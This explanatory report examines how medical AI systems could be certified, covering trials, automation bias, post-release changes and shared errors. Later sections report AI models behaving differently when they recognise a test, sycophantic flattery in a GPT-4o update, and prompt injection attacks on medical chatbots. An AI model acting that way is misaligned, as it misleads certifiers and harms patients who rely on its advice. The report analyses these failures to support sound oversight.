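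Google's project became Waymo, whose taxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a reduction of 95 per cent, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. That difference is far too large to be luck. The most pessimistic part of the RAND calculation assumed a small improvement, but the actual reduction in crashes with injuries was large enough to detect much sooner.

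Even now, it is harder to show that deaths are rare. At the RAND report's national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Showing that Waymo matches that rate would take 275 million miles with no deaths, slightly more than it had driven, or about 435 million miles with one death.

The results also apply only to the driving that produced them. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the taxis use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who accepts the RAND conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free mileage, but points out that the calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same. In another message with the same heading, a co-author of a reply to RAND argues that it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds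 to people's prior confidence, since nobody would build such a car without many precautions. A medical certifier could likewise count earlier tests as prior evidence, if it stated how much weight it gave them.

### What a certifier can show before release

The same arithmetic separates the claims that a certifier could support before the blood-pressure system goes on sale from those that have to wait.

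| Claim | Cases needed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals or referrals below 1 in 20 | About 630, if the true rate is 3 per cent | Before release |
| Dangerous renewals below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 with none, or 6,300 with at most two | Before release |
| The same limit for each of the five drugs | 15,000 with none | Before release, at considerable cost |
| Dangerous renewals no more than 1 in 2,000 above the doctors' rate | About 24,700 in each group, if both rates are 1 in 2,000 | Before release, if many clinics run the system silently alongside their doctors |
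| Fewer than 1 renewal in 100,000 causes a death | 300,000 with no such deaths | Only after release |

If three doctors each spent five minutes on each of 3,000 renewals, they would work 750 hours in total, which a company could afford. In the test on 24,700 requests, they would need more than 6,000 hours to review the system's decisions alone. No silent trial could support the claim about deaths, because the system's decisions would not reach any patients.

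At 200,000 renewals a year, the system would reach 300,000 cases within 18 months of release, but someone would still have to find out what happened to the patients. This is much easier with cars, because a serious crash is hard to overlook and Waymo has to report its crashes to federal authorities. Deaths from a bad renewal can go unnoticed, so the operator would have to link its renewals to hospital and death records. It would also have to compare its patients with similar ones whose doctors renewed the same drugs, since some people in both groups would have died anyway.

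## Whether test results hold when real people use the system

A certifier who finds no dangerous renewals in 3,000 test requests still has to assume that the system will do as well when patients type the requests and doctors act on the answers. People who trust evaluations think this is usually a safe assumption, because an unchanged program that spots a dangerous potassium result in a test should spot the same result in a clinic. Doctronic relied on similar reasoning when it gave Utah its results from 500 urgent-care cases.

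People who demand trials reply that tests supply the facts the system needs and leave out the person who acts on its answer. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, argues that exam and benchmark results reveal little about how safely a system would prescribe in everyday practice. He wants prospective studies showing that patients treated by the system do at least as well as patients under established care.

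### Members of the public with a chatbot

The best-known evidence for trials comes from an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in 2026, in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language models identified the correct condition in 94.9 per cent of scenarios when tested alone, but people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5 per cent. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, add that people with a model did no better than people without one, and attribute the gap to users' difficulty in giving the model the necessary details.

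The models are old, since Sayres and other Google researchers were already discussing the result in October 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with members of the public and 2026 models, so the 34.5 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. The participants were also acting out someone else's illness, and a person in real pain might describe it better or worse. But more medical knowledge could hardly have closed the gap, because the models already had nearly all the knowledge the scenarios required.

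### Facts that patients leave out

Doctors ask questions when a patient's complaint is vague. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. They tested whether newer AI models also ask such questions, using three that approximated ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in July 2026.

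In one of the four written cases, the patient reports throwing up and suspects food poisoning. Later messages reveal that the patient takes injections for diabetes, has skipped a dose and is breathing strangely. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. All three models first recommended home care for an upset stomach, and none of their replies included a question about chronic illness or regular medicines. Once the patient mentioned the skipped injection, the replies from all three identified the danger.

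In 9 of 12 runs across the four cases, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. With a short instruction to ask first, no first reply did this. The instruction did less to make the models ask the right question. In a harder version of the vomiting case, a simulated patient revealed facts only when asked. Before a scripted remark revealed the patient's diabetes, the condition came up in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it.

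This small demonstration shows that a model can interpret a fact correctly and still fail to elicit it. It included no doctors for comparison and can't show how often such failures happen. The models' questions were also sensible when the opening message was alarming ("chest hurt").

Other tests of recent models found related weaknesses. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), six models did worse at emergency triage when they received the facts in stages than when they received them all at once, and they gained little from the later facts. In *PSEBench* (2026), which tests how models sort reports of patient safety incidents, some open models reached the right verdict in 70 to 90 per cent of cases but scored as low as 36.5 per cent at noticing that information was missing.

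Automatic markers can also miss this failure. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested systems with the second half of a user's last message withheld. GPT-5.5 responded to one such message with a detailed three-month plan for postpartum depression, without mentioning that important information might be missing. A human panel, which included the study's author, judged 23 of 50 answers inappropriate. When GPT-5.5 marked the same 50 answers, it accepted 16 of those 23. A certifier who relied on GPT-5.5's marks would have thought the systems much safer than the panel did.

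An artificial test can also make a system look worse than it is in practice. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health told more than half of the patients with emergencies to get checked within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such failures to how researchers pose the questions.

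Developers can design a system to ask users more questions. Sayres and colleagues had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two chatbots, in random order. They preferred the one that asked for details before settling on an answer. This shows that users will put up with questions, but the researchers measured satisfaction, not whether the answers were right.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested Google's AMIE, a system that takes medical histories by text chat, with real patients who had urgent concerns at an American primary care clinic. AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, although it couldn't see the patients' records. Because AMIE had earlier done well with simulated patients, this is the best evidence so far for trusting evaluations. But the study was testing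 feasibility, and diagnoses and plans of similar overall quality could still differ in rare, dangerous ways.

### An AI check on clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of the patients. In early 2025 Penda gave a randomly chosen half of these officers AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It read their notes as they worked and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The officers had to acknowledge a red alert but could then ignore it.

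*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

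The tool's effect depended heavily on how Penda introduced it. In the first month the reductions were 6 and 4 per cent, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Penda sped up the software, coached clinicians, and told each one how often they left red alerts unresolved. It also asked them to write their notes before sending the patient to the pharmacy, so that any warning would appear before the patient had the drugs. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent, while it stayed at about 40 per cent among the rest. Penda used GPT-4o throughout, so nobody could have predicted the change from the model's benchmark scores.

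A second team, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, then ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, with patients' recovery as the main outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that the trial enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Experts decided which patients' treatment had failed within 14 days. The table compares the two studies, using approximate error rates calculated from the published reductions.

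| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a diagnostic error (first study) | 35% | 29% |
| Visits with a treatment error (first study) | 57% | 49% |
| Patients not feeling better after eight days (first study) | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Treatment failure within 14 days (trial) | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The trial found no statistically significant difference in patients' recovery, either before or after adjustment for clinic and clinician. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The direction probably changed because the two groups were unevenly spread among the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the patients in the AI group and 401 of those in the other group.

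The trial makes a large benefit unlikely. The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer and one more treatment failures per 1,000 patients. Yet their experts found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians who had the tool.

At least two things could explain this. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real reduction in errors may barely affect how many are well two weeks later. The raters in both studies also worked from written records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have been better note-writing. Epocrates, a medical reference service, quotes trial co-author Bilal Mateen as saying that turning better decisions into measurable benefit is "much more challenging".

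The trial found no sign that the tool harmed anyone, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that it was too small to rule out rare, severe harm. Detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also tested clinicians who had the tool's advice, so it can't show how GPT-4o would have done alone.

### Doctors who accept the wrong answer

Many proposals for medical AI rely on a doctor to catch the system's mistakes, as Utah's pilots do in their early stages. That protection is weaker if doctors are prone to automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when their own judgment or the evidence should have led them to correct it.

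Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians working in dermatology on 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, the physician answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources, rated whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent after they saw the AI system's answers.

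The danger arose when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. In these cases, physicians kept their own answer 92 per cent of the time when they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but only 35 per cent of the time when they thought at least one did. These figures come from just 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign convincing sources at random, so harder questions could explain part of the difference. Chanda's team also points out that physicians didn't defer blindly to the AI. They rejected the wrong advice in most of the 48 cases, but were sometimes persuaded by evidence that seemed relevant and wasn't.

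The difference could decide whether human review is good enough. Suppose the blood-pressure system proposes a dangerous renewal once in 500 requests and a doctor checks each proposal. If doctors catch 92 per cent of the dangerous ones, about 1 in 6,250 requests leads to a dangerous renewal, which is within the limit of 1 in 1,000. If they catch 35 per cent, the rate is about 1 in 770 and the system fails. Real reviewers might do worse than the physicians in the experiment, because they usually see the AI's proposal first, while the physicians had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

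Clinicians also reject good advice. The experts in the Kenyan trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20 per cent of cases and ignored it in 23 per cent. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72 per cent. Uncertainty about legal liability may add to the problem in the United States. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American physicians about an AI tool for recommending drugs, and found that this uncertainty would lead them to avoid its advice.

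Evidence about lawyers is thinner. In a randomised trial reported in 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students complete six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with the legal research product Vincent AI, or with no AI. Both tools made the students faster at most tasks. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but handed in some invented material. Students using Vincent, which retrieves real legal sources, handed in about as much invented material as those working without AI. A test of o1-preview alone could have measured how often it invents law, but not how often a student would check its work. Practising lawyers with a client and a reputation to protect might check more carefully.

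### A sepsis alarm in a different hospital

Results can also change when a system is used on different patients. Bergman's example is the Epic Sepsis Model, from Epic, a company whose software manages patient records for many American hospitals. In its own documents, Epic reported a score between 0.76 and 0.83 for how well the model separated patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

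Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on more than 38,000 admissions to their own hospital and reported a score of 0.63 in 2021. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alarm in 18 per cent of all admissions. Different definitions of sepsis may explain some of the gap, but that doesn't help a hospital that bought the model because of the earlier figures.

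Epic's product was a conventional statistical model, and a modern language model may handle unfamiliar records better, but it still depends on what those records contain. A system tested at clinics that order a potassium test every year could do much worse at clinics that rarely order one, even with the same software and the same kind of patient.

### Trials of models that nobody sells

A strong argument for trusting evaluations is that trials take so long that their results apply to older models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 publications on medical language models from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 2.5 per cent described a randomised, controlled or prospective study. Among the randomised trials that named a model, the typical trial tested one released 21 months before publication, compared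 with 3 months for the typical preprint. Half of those trials didn't give enough detail to identify the model's version.

The delay may be partly avoidable. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62 per cent of the randomised trials had tested a family of models that its developer no longer updated. Trials of families still in development, of which there were only 22, were no further behind than other studies of such families. The researchers suggest naming the newest available model when registering a trial, or treating the model as a replaceable part.

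An old trial can also remain useful as evidence about how people behave. Penda's clinicians ignored red alerts until someone coached them, and a better model would not by itself have made them read the warnings. Evidence about patients and clinicians probably stays valid for longer than evidence about a model's knowledge, which can be updated with a new model's test scores. A certifier would still need fresh evidence if the new model talked to patients differently, because that could change which facts patients mention.

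### A trial for the blood-pressure system

The blood-pressure system's use is narrow enough that one trial could show whether its test results hold in real use. A certifier could recruit clinics throughout the state, including some that seldom order blood tests, and randomly assign patients who ask for a renewal to either the system or their usual doctor. The certifier would count only each patient's first request and need about 24,700 patients in each group to compare the rates of dangerous renewals within the margin of 1 in 2,000.

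Reviewers who read only what the system had recorded would not know what it had failed to ask. A nurse would phone every patient in both groups afterwards to ask about pregnancy, other medicines and new symptoms, and add the answers to the file. Three doctors would then judge each decision without knowing who had made it. At ten minutes each, the calls would take about 8,200 hours. That would be expensive, but a company that expects to handle 200,000 renewals a year could afford it. Pharmacies would hold each approved renewal until a doctor had seen the nurse's notes, so that a dangerous approval would still count as a failure by the system but the patient would not receive the medicine.

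The certifier would also run every request in the system's group a second time, with the nurse's notes included from the start. Suppose the system approved 8 dangerous renewals with the complete files and 35 in its conversations with patients. A good evaluation would have reported the first rate, about 1 in 3,100, but patients would face the second, about 1 in 700, so the system should fail. The company would learn that most of the dangerous renewals came from questions its system hadn't asked, and could start by fixing that.

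## Failures that testing before release does not catch

Suppose the company teaches its system to ask the missing questions, repeats the trial and passes. The certificate then covers the system only as it ran during the trial, with patients who had no reason to deceive it. Several kinds of failure could still appear after release, and a larger trial of the same kind would miss most of them.

### Changes after the test

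An AI product combines a model, a system prompt (the written instructions the company places before every conversation), and ordinary software that controls what the model receives. The company can change any of these in an afternoon without its customers knowing.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in the spring of 2026. Users complained that the answers had got worse. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, after a long break in a session, but a bug deleted it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Developers who used the models directly noticed no change, because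 all three faults were in the product built around the models.

The word limit is the most worrying of these for a certifier, because Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no decline. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time, ran a broader set of evaluations, and found a 3 per cent drop in one of them. They withdrew the limit four days after releasing it. A similar instruction could lead the blood-pressure system to skip the question about pregnancy to keep a conversation short.

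Companies sometimes change a model without announcing it. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how OpenAI's models respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. When they tested the same named model two months apart, its behaviour had reversed. *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces* (2026) also warns against treating the name in a chatbot's menu as proof of which version is running. A certifier would therefore need the company's own log of every change.

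The best safeguard is to treat each change as a new version and run the tests again. A change control plan could require this. The Claude Code episode is fair evidence for retesting, since the broader tests found the fault. Anthropic now runs those tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and gradually releases any change that might make the model less capable.

Gradual release mostly catches frequent faults. The blood-pressure system handles about 550 requests a day, so a release to a tenth of patients would cover about 55 a day. If an update made one renewal in 20 dangerous, doctors who read every decision would see two or three on the first day. If it made one in 500 dangerous, they would wait nine days on average to see one, and by then the company might have released the update to everyone.

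### The product people use

Researchers usually test a model through its API, which lets their software send text directly to the model. Patients use an app or a website, where the company may add instructions, filters and tools.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions through the API and the chatbot app, within seconds of each other, to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and the answers were more consistent. For ChatGPT, the difference was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. The researchers couldn't confirm that the API and the app used exactly the same model, so a difference in versions may explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, API test results may not reflect the accuracy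 of the answers a patient gets from the app.

A model can behave better or worse through its API than in the consumer product. In the conversations that Kirgis and colleagues ran, GPT-4o flattered users, reinforced delusions and did other harmful things nearly twice as much through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 was somewhat worse in ChatGPT. A test through the API could therefore fail a good product or pass a bad one. Answers can also differ in quality between a computer and a phone. In *Large Language Models for Traumatic Dental Injuries Across Web‐Based and Mobile‐Based Interfaces*, ChatGPT-4o gave better open-ended answers on the web, Qwen2.5-Max gave better ones on mobile, and two other models showed no significant difference.

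A test can also leave out tools that the product uses. When Anthropic asked two of its models about the 2026 American midterm elections, the models searched the web 92 and 95 per cent of the time. A test without web search would therefore measure answers that few people asking those questions would get.

A certifier can avoid these mismatches by testing the finished product through the app, from ordinary accounts. Imitating the app through the API is not an adequate substitute. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' instructions and adjusted the API's settings, but neither reliably removed the gap. Testing through the app is slower but practical. The team limited itself to 150 questions every three hours, and at that pace a certifier could submit 3,000 renewal requests in 60 hours.

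### One mistake repeated everywhere

Taking lisinopril with sacubitril, a heart-failure drug, is dangerous because the combination can make a patient's throat swell shut. If one patient in 10,000 asks for lisinopril while taking sacubitril, a doctor who wrongly believes the combination is safe and has 2,000 patients will probably never meet such a patient. If ten of the 500 doctors needed to look after a million people share this belief, they will endanger about two patients in total. An AI system with the same mistaken belief, serving the same million people, would endanger all 100 such patients.

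An average can hide this difference. If the system had a 1 in 50 chance of containing the mistake, the expected number of endangered patients would be two, the same as for the doctors, but the actual number would be either zero or 100. The certifier's test probably wouldn't show which, because there is a 74 per cent chance that 3,000 randomly chosen requests would include no patient taking both drugs.

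Doctors also catch one another's mistakes, which is harder if they all rely on one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes how a shared model's errors become perfectly correlated across the institutions that use it, a problem Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared rule can look best to each institution and still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judges would.

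A second opinion from another company's model helps less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. Errors coincided more among more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

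*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such estimates depend on how the analyst expects independent models to behave, and that the similarity they find can almost disappear under a different assumption. This is a fair criticism of the claim that models are too alike, since models can make the same mistake independently, just as two students can choose the same tempting wrong answer without copying. But when two models miss the same danger, the patient is at the same risk whether or not they missed it independently.

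When many people use the same AI system, a fault can spread quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's evaluations generally looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The rollout took two days. Two days later the company recognised the problem and changed the model's instructions that night. It began restoring the old version the next day, and the process took about 24 hours.

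OpenAI spread and removed a habit within a week, whereas a profession would take years to pick up or drop one. Central control is therefore an advantage if someone notices the fault. Clinics should report problems to one place, so that the same person hears about two swollen throats in different towns. A company could also add a check that doesn't rely on a language model, such as a fixed list of dangerous drug combinations in the pharmacy's software. The list would stop the lisinopril renewal whatever the model recommended, as long as somebody had included the combination with sacubitril.

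### Persistent patients and hidden instructions

A patient who has run out of tablets might tell the system that her doctor called the potassium test unnecessary, and repeat this more angrily when it asks for the result. A competent doctor would sympathise and still want the test. A language model may give in, partly because developers train models to produce answers that people like. OpenAI thinks one cause of its faulty update was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

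Kirgis and colleagues found about a third as much harmful behaviour from GPT-5 as from GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely challenged them. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The method is still useful because the researchers had another AI model play the user for 20 turns and graded every reply. GPT-4o's referrals to outside help in ChatGPT peaked at the fourth turn, so a test with only one message would have misrepresented the rest of the conversation.

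Someone can also change a system's behaviour through prompt injection, which means inserting text, for example in a document, that the model treats as an instruction instead of as information. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports that such attacks succeeded in 94.4 per cent of trials in a simulation of 216 patient conversations. A simulation can't show how often people would try this in a clinic. Few would do it to get blood-pressure tablets, though some might to get opioids. Legal work is more exposed, because a system that reviews contracts reads documents written by the other side, who may gain if it overlooks a clause.

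*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* recommends several layers of protection for health systems, since an attack that gets past one may fail at the next. For a narrow product, the most dependable layer is ordinary software that limits what the model can do. The blood-pressure system is allowed to renew only five drugs at an unchanged dose, so a program outside the model can block any other prescription, whatever instructions an uploaded letter contains. The same program can block a lisinopril renewal if there is no recent potassium result, even if the patient insists.

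The argument for these limits is based on how the software works, and a certifier can check them by trying to break them. They don't help much with a system that gives open-ended advice, because nobody can list all the acceptable answers. For such a system, the certifier would have to test it with insistent users and altered documents and count how often these made it give an unacceptable answer. Attackers will keep inventing new methods, so a good result would become outdated sooner than a result about drug doses.

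### Behaviour that changes during a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. This ability matters to a certifier if a system is more careful when it recognises a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell evaluations from real use, using 746 records. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the models scored between 76 and 89 per cent. The newest model from each of the three big developers did better than that company's older ones, so models released since can probably do at least as well.

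The study measured whether a model recognises a test when asked, not whether it notices unprompted or behaves differently as a result. Li and colleagues cite some evidence that recognition affects behaviour, from experiments in which researchers changed how safely a model behaved by altering the internal activity associated with recognising a test. How much this affects clinical systems is unknown, but even a moderate effect could mislead a certifier.

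Suppose the blood-pressure system issues a dangerous renewal once in 5,000 requests when it classifies the request as a test and once in 500 otherwise. Suppose also that it classifies 90 per cent of test requests and 20 per cent of real requests as tests, which would put it within the range of scores in the study. The certifier would measure about 1 dangerous renewal in 2,600 requests, well within the limit of 1 in 1,000, but the rate for patients would be about 1 in 610, which exceeds the limit.

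More realistic tests should narrow the gap, but nobody has shown by how much. Many standard evaluations are easy to recognise. For a subset of them, the three leading models in the study classified the records as tests more than 83 per cent of the time on average. The same researchers found that models called real coding conversations tests about half the time, so models do not reliably tell the two apart. A test can be made more realistic by taking a real conversation and having the model under test rewrite the most recent replies. The researchers found that traces of the original model remained even when they replaced the last nine messages, and these traces affected whether a model took the conversation for a test.

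For the blood-pressure system, a silent trial is a better safeguard because every request comes from a real patient. The certifier would have to make sure that the system had the same instructions and tools as in ordinary use, since a missing pharmacy connection could let it detect the test. After release, the certifier should review a sample of decisions. If dangerous renewals were several times as common as in the trial, patients would need protection whatever the cause, which could be evaluation awareness, a change in the software or different patients.

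### Duties beyond giving the right answer

Professionals owe people more than correct advice. A lawyer must not act for both sides in a dispute or reveal a client's secrets. A doctor should tell a patient about a harmful mistake, refer her elsewhere when a problem is beyond the doctor's competence, and follow up on a worrying test result. Most evaluations that doctors and lawyers have built hardly test these duties, because they consist of giving a system one task and grading its output.

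The blood-pressure system could score well on renewals and still breach duties of loyalty, confidentiality and follow-up. If the company earns a fee only when the system approves a request, it has a reason to make the system approve requests more readily. The system could reveal one patient's record to another. It could also renew lisinopril correctly on Monday and do nothing when a laboratory reports high potassium on Wednesday, because nobody designed it to monitor patients after a decision.

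In the best recent measurements, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred troubled users to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. A company that built a health service on the API could therefore have got the model's fluency without most of its referrals. This kind of conduct is also hard to grade. Two research assistants in the study marked eight behaviours, and the correlation between their marks was only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

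Candour depends more on the company than on the model. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. It then published a frank account of its mistakes. A doctor would also be expected to tell the people affected. If the blood-pressure company discovered that a fault had endangered 100 patients, posting a general announcement on its website would be much worse than phoning each of them.

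A certifier could test several of these duties with people posing as patients:

- For follow-up, it could send the system a dangerous blood result two days after a renewal and record whether anyone contacts the patient.
- For confidentiality, one "patient" could ask about another's prescriptions.
- For loyalty, it could submit identical requests while changing only what the company stands to earn.

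To test candour, a certifier would have to plant a mistake and see whether the company told the patient. None of these tests has much of a track record yet. Making named people responsible, as at Garfield AI, is a more familiar safeguard, but it doesn't show how often a firm breaches these duties.

### The six approaches compared

In the table, "prevents" means an approach can keep a failure from reaching patients or clients, "detects" means it can reveal the failure before or after release, and "compensates" means it can pay injured people. A dash means the approach does none of these reliably.

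| Failure | Examinations | Work samples | Device clearance | Staged licensing | Private certification | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes after the test | – | Detects, if repeated | Prevents some | Detects | Detects, if repeated | Compensates |
| Tested product differs from the one in use | – | Detects, if run through the app | Prevents | Detects | Detects, if run through the app | Compensates |
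| Shared errors | – | Detects common ones | Detects common ones | Prevents some | Detects common ones | Compensates, up to what the company can pay |
| Pressure and hidden instructions | – | Detects known kinds | Detects known kinds | Detects some | Detects known kinds | Compensates |
| Different behaviour in tests | – | – | Detects, with a silent trial | Detects | – | Compensates |
| Neglected duties | – | Detects a few | – | Prevents some | Detects some | Compensates rarely |

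Some of these entries are open to dispute. Device clearance prevents only some harmful changes because the company usually decides first whether a change is significant enough to need a new submission, and it may consider one extra sentence in the instructions trivial. Clearance is better at keeping the marketed product the same as the tested one, since the FDA authorises a particular device. It would be less effective at this for a device that relied on another company's model, because that model might change without notice.

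Staged licensing can limit how many patients a shared error affects while a system is new. This protection ends when the limits are lifted, which the Cicero Institute's act would do early for many of the sickest patients. Supervised practice can also reveal that a system behaves better in tests than in real cases, but only if the supervising doctor checks those cases carefully.

Private certification has a dash for different behaviour in tests because certifiers mostly submit their own test cases. A certifier that ran silent trials at clinics would get the same entry as device clearance. Private certification's entry for later changes depends on the contract or the law. Even Connecticut's rule on reassessment after material changes might not cover a rewritten system prompt.

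Examinations do not catch neglected duties, even though most American states require lawyers to pass a separate ethics exam. A model can answer every exam question about conflicts of interest correctly and still be run by a company that profits from breaking the rule.

Liability deters carelessness, but it doesn't deserve "prevents" in every row. Deterrence is weakest where patients don't notice what went wrong. For example, they may never learn that a system favoured the more profitable answer. A patient may also notice that their records leaked and still have no injury that a court will pay for.
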